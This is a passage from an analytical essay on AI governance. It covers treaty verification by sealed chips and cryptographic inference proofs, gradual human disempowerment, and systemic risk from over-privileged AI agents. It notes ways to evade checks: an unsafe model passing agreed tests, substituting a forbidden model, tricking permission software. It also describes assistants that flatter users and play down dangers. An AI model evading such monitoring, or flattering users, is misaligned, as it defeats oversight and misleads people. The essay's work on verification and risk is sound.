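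That pilot involved partners who wanted it to work. A treaty would need chips that could resist tampering by a government with unlimited time, expert engineers and the machine in its own building. Nobody has shown that today's chips can do this. China would also have to trust an American chip designer, or the United States would have to trust a Chinese one.

Cryptographic proofs would avoid the need to trust a chip. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system for proving that a particular model produced a particular answer. The company publishes a commitment, which fixes the model's identity without revealing its weights. It can then attach to each answer a mathematical proof that the committed model produced it. Anyone who has the commitment can check the proof, so the company could not secretly substitute another model. Anthropic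 suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI.

Such proofs have usually required much more computing than the work they prove, which is a serious obstacle for a company that answers millions of questions an hour. They also have two gaps in common with sealed hardware. First, a company could prove that an approved model produced one answer while running a forbidden model on other chips, so inspectors would still need to account for the chips. Second, an unsafe model can pass every agreed test if the tests measure the wrong things.

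### What employees could reveal

A secret project needs people as well as chips. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, and each decides independently. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is 87 per cent if 200 people know, and 18 per cent if 20 know. A government could reduce these chances by choosing loyal staff and threatening them.

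Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes one of the most readily available methods, since they need no new technology. Employees would privately report only violations of the agreement to inspectors, which would protect a company's other secrets. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for conflicting accounts. Better lie detectors might make these interviews more revealing, but governments could abuse the detectors. Harack and colleagues doubt that evidence from employees is reliable enough to support a treaty by itself, though it could provide a second check while engineers develop devices.

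Interviews intrude on people more than an electric current sensor does, but much less than surveillance, because they are occasional and involve only people who work on advanced AI. Intelligence agencies go further when they intercept messages or recruit informants, and they do not need the other side's permission. Governments that cannot inspect each other's data centres will probably rely more on spying, so a good monitoring device could reduce how much they watch people.

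### Will the monitoring stay in data centres?

Supporters of facility monitoring compare large data centres to factories, arguing that governments could inspect a few hundred sites and leave private life alone. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, partly to prevent government overreach. By early 2025, frontier developers were already close to using hundreds of thousands of chips, so governments could set the threshold much higher and still cover these developers. Projects of that size cost billions of dollars, and few organizations can pay for one.

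Sceptics reply that the same rule will require checks on ordinary computers as useful systems come to fit on smaller hardware. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 chips, but anyone can download it, and a single server with eight advanced chips can run it. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether a frontier model must run at large scale to be dangerous, and that checking small-scale use could mean intruding on consumer hardware.

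The two sides disagree about whether dangerous AI will need large data centres for as long as governments need to control it. The record so far supports both, since the most capable models have needed more and more chips, while the number needed to reach any given level of capability has fallen.

Baker and colleagues do not expect any fixed limit to last forever. They want governments to monitor the newest models and use the time before similar ones spread to prepare defences. This plan is reasonable for cyberattacks, because software companies can use a new model to find and repair flaws before criminals have one like it. It is less reassuring for biological weapons, since a vaccine can take far longer to develop and distribute than a software update. Where no adequate defence exists, a government would have to keep the capability from everyone, and its inspectors would have to check smaller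 and smaller machines as those became able to provide it.

An agreement could protect privacy by limiting inspections to the 200 largest sites. Inspections would then never reach home computers, however much algorithms improved, but dangerous systems might eventually run on machines that nobody checked. An agreement that permanently banned a particular capability could not protect privacy in the same way.

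Even inspections confined to large sites can affect private life, because millions of people use the models that run there. Under the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the operator must keep the original data for as long as the agreement requires. For a chatbot company, that data includes users' questions and the answers. The logs that Larsen and Dean propose include fields for the user and the transcript for some kinds of work, although companies would publish only totals. An inspector who receives hashes or totals is not watching anybody, but the company would hold an archive of private conversations that a government could later demand for another purpose. Frequent inspections would reduce this risk, because companies could delete most of the data soon after each one.

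How much inspectors need to know about users also depends on the rule. Inspectors can enforce a limit on training by measuring chip time, without reading what people ask a chatbot. To enforce a limit on AI research by finished models, they have to know what the models are working on, which may mean reading some of the instructions and results. They could check only the work of a developer's own staff and AI agents, unless outsiders could do the same research through an ordinary customer account. In that case, inspectors or their software would have to examine customers' work too.

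## Harm from many users who each rely on AI a little more

Data-centre inspections can show how much computing a developer does, but much of AI's effect on society depends on how people use the finished models. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes risks that can arise without any AI system behaving badly. They come from many people and organizations using AI at once, so nobody is clearly responsible for them.

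### How people could lose influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), the best-known argument of this kind, claims that humanity could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and government through a long series of sensible decisions to let AI do what people used to do.

They start from the claim that these institutions currently serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. A less obvious reason is that the institutions need people. Companies need workers, who then have wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. Governments that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

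Looms and calculators took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest, but AI may eventually do almost all mental work and remove the need for people to do it. Each step towards that point benefits whoever takes it. A company that drops human review can keep up with its rivals, a ministry that uses AI can process claims more cheaply, and a student can skip learning a skill that AI may soon make worthless.

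Kulveit and colleagues add that a loss of influence in one area would spread to others. Companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, and so weaken the laws and attitudes that might have restrained them. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but have little say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities.

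The incentives resemble those of the hundred developers. A company that refuses to delegate loses business to companies that do, and its refusal hardly affects the total.

### Sudden and accumulated catastrophes

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks. A decisive catastrophe is a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms weaken society until it cannot recover from a shock it might once have survived. She compares the process to the build-up of greenhouse gases.

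In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, years of AI-made propaganda, insecure household devices, mass surveillance and unemployment have left people poor and distrustful. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents, markets crash, and governments that no longer trust one another drift into war. One objection is that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is evidence that shocks spread, but it is weaker evidence that they become irreversible, because the world recovered.

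In July 2026 the computer scientist Boaz Barak described a similar "hot mess" on Windows on Theory, in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* He imagines job losses that turn the public against AI and slow the construction of data centres. Computing power becomes scarce, and companies reserve it for their richest customers. After a terrorist attack that used AI, the American government panics and restricts new models to laboratories and national security, a hasty attempt at control that makes matters worse. China starts its own secret programme, and eventually one side strikes first. Barak expects AI to turn out well, but thinks that if it doesn't, a combination of failures like this is the most likely reason.

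### Would people let it happen?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives reasons to doubt that everyone would lose power in this way. Even if nobody earned wages, people would still own companies and land, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. Wealth might become extremely concentrated, but the few people who held it would remain in charge. With honest AI advisers, they would see any threat to their position and could cooperate to prevent it. The essay also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, and that handing decisions to a trustworthy AI could be an improvement, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

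Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the point about taxes. If citizens live on government payments instead of funding the government through taxes on their work, they depend on the state more than it depends on them. Legal ownership may not help much either. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king does not decide how to spend them. However, British kings lost that power through civil war and revolution, which were obvious to people at the time.

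The essay also concedes that the threat is more plausible if AI systems are slightly untrustworthy without seeking power. Companies might compete to sell assistants that flatter their users and play down distant dangers, and a shrinking minority of people would want franker advice. In any case, it would matter little to most citizens whether they had lost their influence to machines or to a few hundred owners.

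Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both Kulveit and Kasirzadeh treat the public as passive. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. The workers AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize. Europe and China also have different institutions from the United States and may adopt AI at different speeds. These are good reasons to doubt that a decline would be smooth and worldwide, but resistance might still fail. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help governments predict and suppress unrest.

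### AI agents with too much access

Giving AI agents broad access is a current example of how small savings for individual developers can create a large shared risk. An AI agent uses a language model to choose actions, such as editing files or sending payments, and software tools to carry them out. Security engineers recommend "least privilege", which means giving a person or program only the access a task requires. But agents are useful because they are flexible, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that this tempts developers to give them broad access from the start.

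*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of an agent connected to GitHub, where programmers store code. One common type of access token lets the agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every code repository its user can reach. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 add-on "skills" for agents and confirmed that 6,590 of them, nearly 10 per cent, went beyond what their tasks required.

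People also check individual actions less as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports Anthropic's finding that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without asking permission about 20 per cent of the time, compared with over 40 per cent for users with 750 sessions. Users approved 93 per cent of the agent's requests for permission, perhaps because most were harmless. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they have not simply stopped paying attention.

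Suppose 10,000 organizations can each save $200,000 a year by giving their AI agents wide permissions. Doing so gives each organization a 1 per cent yearly chance of a failure that costs it $5 million, which is an average cost of $50,000 a year. Each organization gains an average of $150,000 a year overall, so they all grant the permissions.

The cost to everyone else depends on how many organizations fail together. If one hospital's computers fail, it can send patients to another, but not if the other hospital's computers have failed too. Suppose, then, that the damage to outsiders grows with the square of the number of simultaneous failures, from $5,000 for one to $500 billion for all 10,000:

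| | Organizations fail independently | One fault affects them all |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures a year | 100 | 100 |
| Typical pattern | About 100 every year | None in most years, but a 1 per cent chance of 10,000 at once |
| Expected yearly damage to outsiders | At most about $50 million | $5 billion |
| Organizations' combined yearly gain | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |

The shared fault makes the expected damage a hundred times larger, although no organization faces a higher risk than before. If only one organization narrows its agents' permissions, it gives up $150,000 and saves outsiders about $1 million in expected damage.

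*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reaches a similar result in more elaborate models, also with invented numbers. Faults in separate AI models average out as the number of agents grows, but a fault in a model they share does not. Insurers worry about other shared causes of failure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) lists malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent, flaws in the protocols most agents use, and the sudden withdrawal of a popular model.

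Using several models may help less than it seems. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that agents from different companies could adopt the same strategy without agreeing to, because they learned from similar data. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which coding agents using 23 models wrote 48 versions of one program, and many versions failed in the same ways. It also cites evidence that different models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) says such mistakes can compound in financial markets because the agents keep reacting to conditions they have jointly changed.

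Nobody knows how likely a mass failure is. Sharing a model also has an advantage, since a provider that finds a flaw can fix it for all its customers at once.

### Providers, organizations and individuals

A remedy can act on the company that provides the model, the organization that deploys it or the person who uses it:

| | Possible remedies | What somebody has to check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
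| Model provider | Safer default settings, testing, a charge on use | The model and the total amount of use | The provider often cannot tell what access a customer needs |
| Deploying organization | Limits on permissions, human approval, a way to keep working without AI | The organization's systems and records | Organizations may comply only on paper |
| Individual | Professional standards, training | The finished work | Most private use falls outside any profession |

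To limit agents' access, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers tie permissions to the current task, that deploying organizations decide which actions need fresh approval, and that cloud companies provide isolated computers for agents to work on. For gradual loss of control more generally, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) assigns much of the work to the people who bring AI into society, because the danger does not come from any single system.

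Limiting an AI agent's permissions to what each task requires is becoming more practical. Companies have usually granted access by job because nobody could reset an employee's permissions for every task. An agent receives its task as text, so software can work out the necessary permissions each time. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) found this feasible. An agent cannot misuse a password it never received, however capable it is. But limits that are too tight block legitimate work, and an attacker might trick the software into granting too much access.

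A law could require such limits, and auditors could check an organization's settings without reading its employees' conversations. The EU AI Act's delayed rules include some duties of this kind. Organizations that deploy "high-risk" systems will have to keep logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee the systems.

Requiring human oversight is easier than making it meaningful. A manager who approves 500 AI decisions in an eight-hour day spends less than a minute on each, on average. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to delegate authority to AI regardless of the letter or spirit of the law, because they would lose so much money by refusing.

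Professional standards can hold individuals responsible for their work without exposing their private use of AI. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The judge could see the fault in the brief itself. Professions could also require trainees to do some work unaided, so that enough people can still check what AI produces. Professional standards work best where people eventually discover the mistakes.

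Another option is to charge for wide permissions. In the example, an annual charge of more than $150,000 would persuade every organization to give them up. Organizations can also use charges internally. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) describes earlier security schemes that charged users more for riskier access, so that they would choose a less powerful option when it was good enough.

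A general charge on AI use would be simpler to collect, since providers already measure use for billing, but it would fall equally on careful and careless customers. It might also have to be very high. If a person does a task for $50 and an AI system does it for $5, the charge must exceed $45, nine times the AI's price, before an employer prefers the person.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest a progressive tax on AI revenue, partly to subsidize human work in important fields. They regard most limits of this kind as stopgaps, because a country that gives up the economic benefits of AI may lose power to one that does not. The tax would also make the government more dependent on AI companies, which is part of the problem they describe.

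### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. These developers cannot monitor the use of these copies, cut off dangerous users, charge for use or force anyone to install a fix. Users can also retrain a model to remove its safeguards.

Large companies already use these models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that Airbnb relied heavily on Qwen, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He called Qwen fast and cheap.

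Downloadable models also let a hospital, for example, analyse patient records without sending them to an AI company, and no provider can suddenly withdraw a model the hospital already has. Downloadable models spread power more widely, too. Barak worries about a future in which only a chosen few can use advanced AI, and banning downloadable models would leave everyone more dependent on a handful of providers.

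Developers can still take precautions before release, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data. But downloadable models keep improving, and Barak concludes that governments will not always be able to keep people from getting dangerous information. Like Baker and colleagues, he would use restrictions on models to gain time to build better defences that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as early detection of new viruses and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

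Duties on deploying organizations also apply when no provider hosts the model. A bank can limit its agents' permissions whether it uses a hosted model or downloads one, and an auditor can check that it has done so. If the law burdened only hosted models, customers would have a reason to switch to downloaded ones.

These measures would still not reach people who run models at home unless somebody monitored their computers. That gap is tolerable for gradual disempowerment, because companies and governments make most of the important decisions to delegate to AI. It would be unacceptable if one person could use a downloaded model to make a weapon capable of killing millions, which would be a Type-1 vulnerability in Bostrom's terms.

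### What providers can count

Harm from widespread reliance on AI only partly meets Bostrom's three conditions. Society can tolerate thousands of organizations that rely on AI too much, and dependence grows slowly. But a fault in a shared model could cause damage within hours, so limits on agents' permissions have to be in place beforehand.

The greatest difficulty is that an individual's use of AI is private and visible mainly to the provider, whereas organizations keep records that auditors can inspect. To penalize people for relying on AI too much, a government would have to read their conversations about work, health and relationships, and most of what it found would be legal and sensible.

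Statistics offer a less intrusive alternative. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude and group them into summaries. It looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs or values, or lead them to hand over personal decisions. Some users, for example, asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and appeared to send them unchanged.

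The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Even a rate of one in 2,000 would mean 50,000 cases a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. A provider that trains its models to please users may therefore make the problem worse, and competition may not correct it.

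The study measured the potential for harm more than harm itself, and single conversations are weak evidence of how somebody's life changes over time. Risky conversations became more common in users' feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but perhaps only because different people were giving feedback. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

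Regulators could nevertheless require large providers to publish figures like these and let an auditor check the method. If the figures worsened, regulators could make providers change how they train their models, without learning any user's name. Similar figures can track how much people delegate to AI at work. Anthropic has used a privacy-preserving method to study about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code.

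Barak would go further and let AI systems monitor users for signs of weapons development. No human would see the data, and strict rules would govern what the monitors could report and how long providers could keep records. This would protect privacy better than human review. But it would still be a form of surveillance because the monitors could report individuals, which publishing a rate does not do.

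Providers' figures would omit downloaded models, so governments would also need to ask organizations directly about their AI use. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of economic output, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. Statistical agencies could collect much of this through business surveys, as they do for employment. Kasirzadeh proposes that regulators in different sectors share such data and watch for combinations of problems, as financial regulators do.

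She answers the objection that these interactions are too complex to track by arguing that their complexity is a reason to look for early warnings. But she acknowledges that researchers do not yet know how to recognize when a society is close to a dangerous threshold. Even without knowing the threshold, governments could use the statistics to decide which industries to inspect and which duties to tighten.
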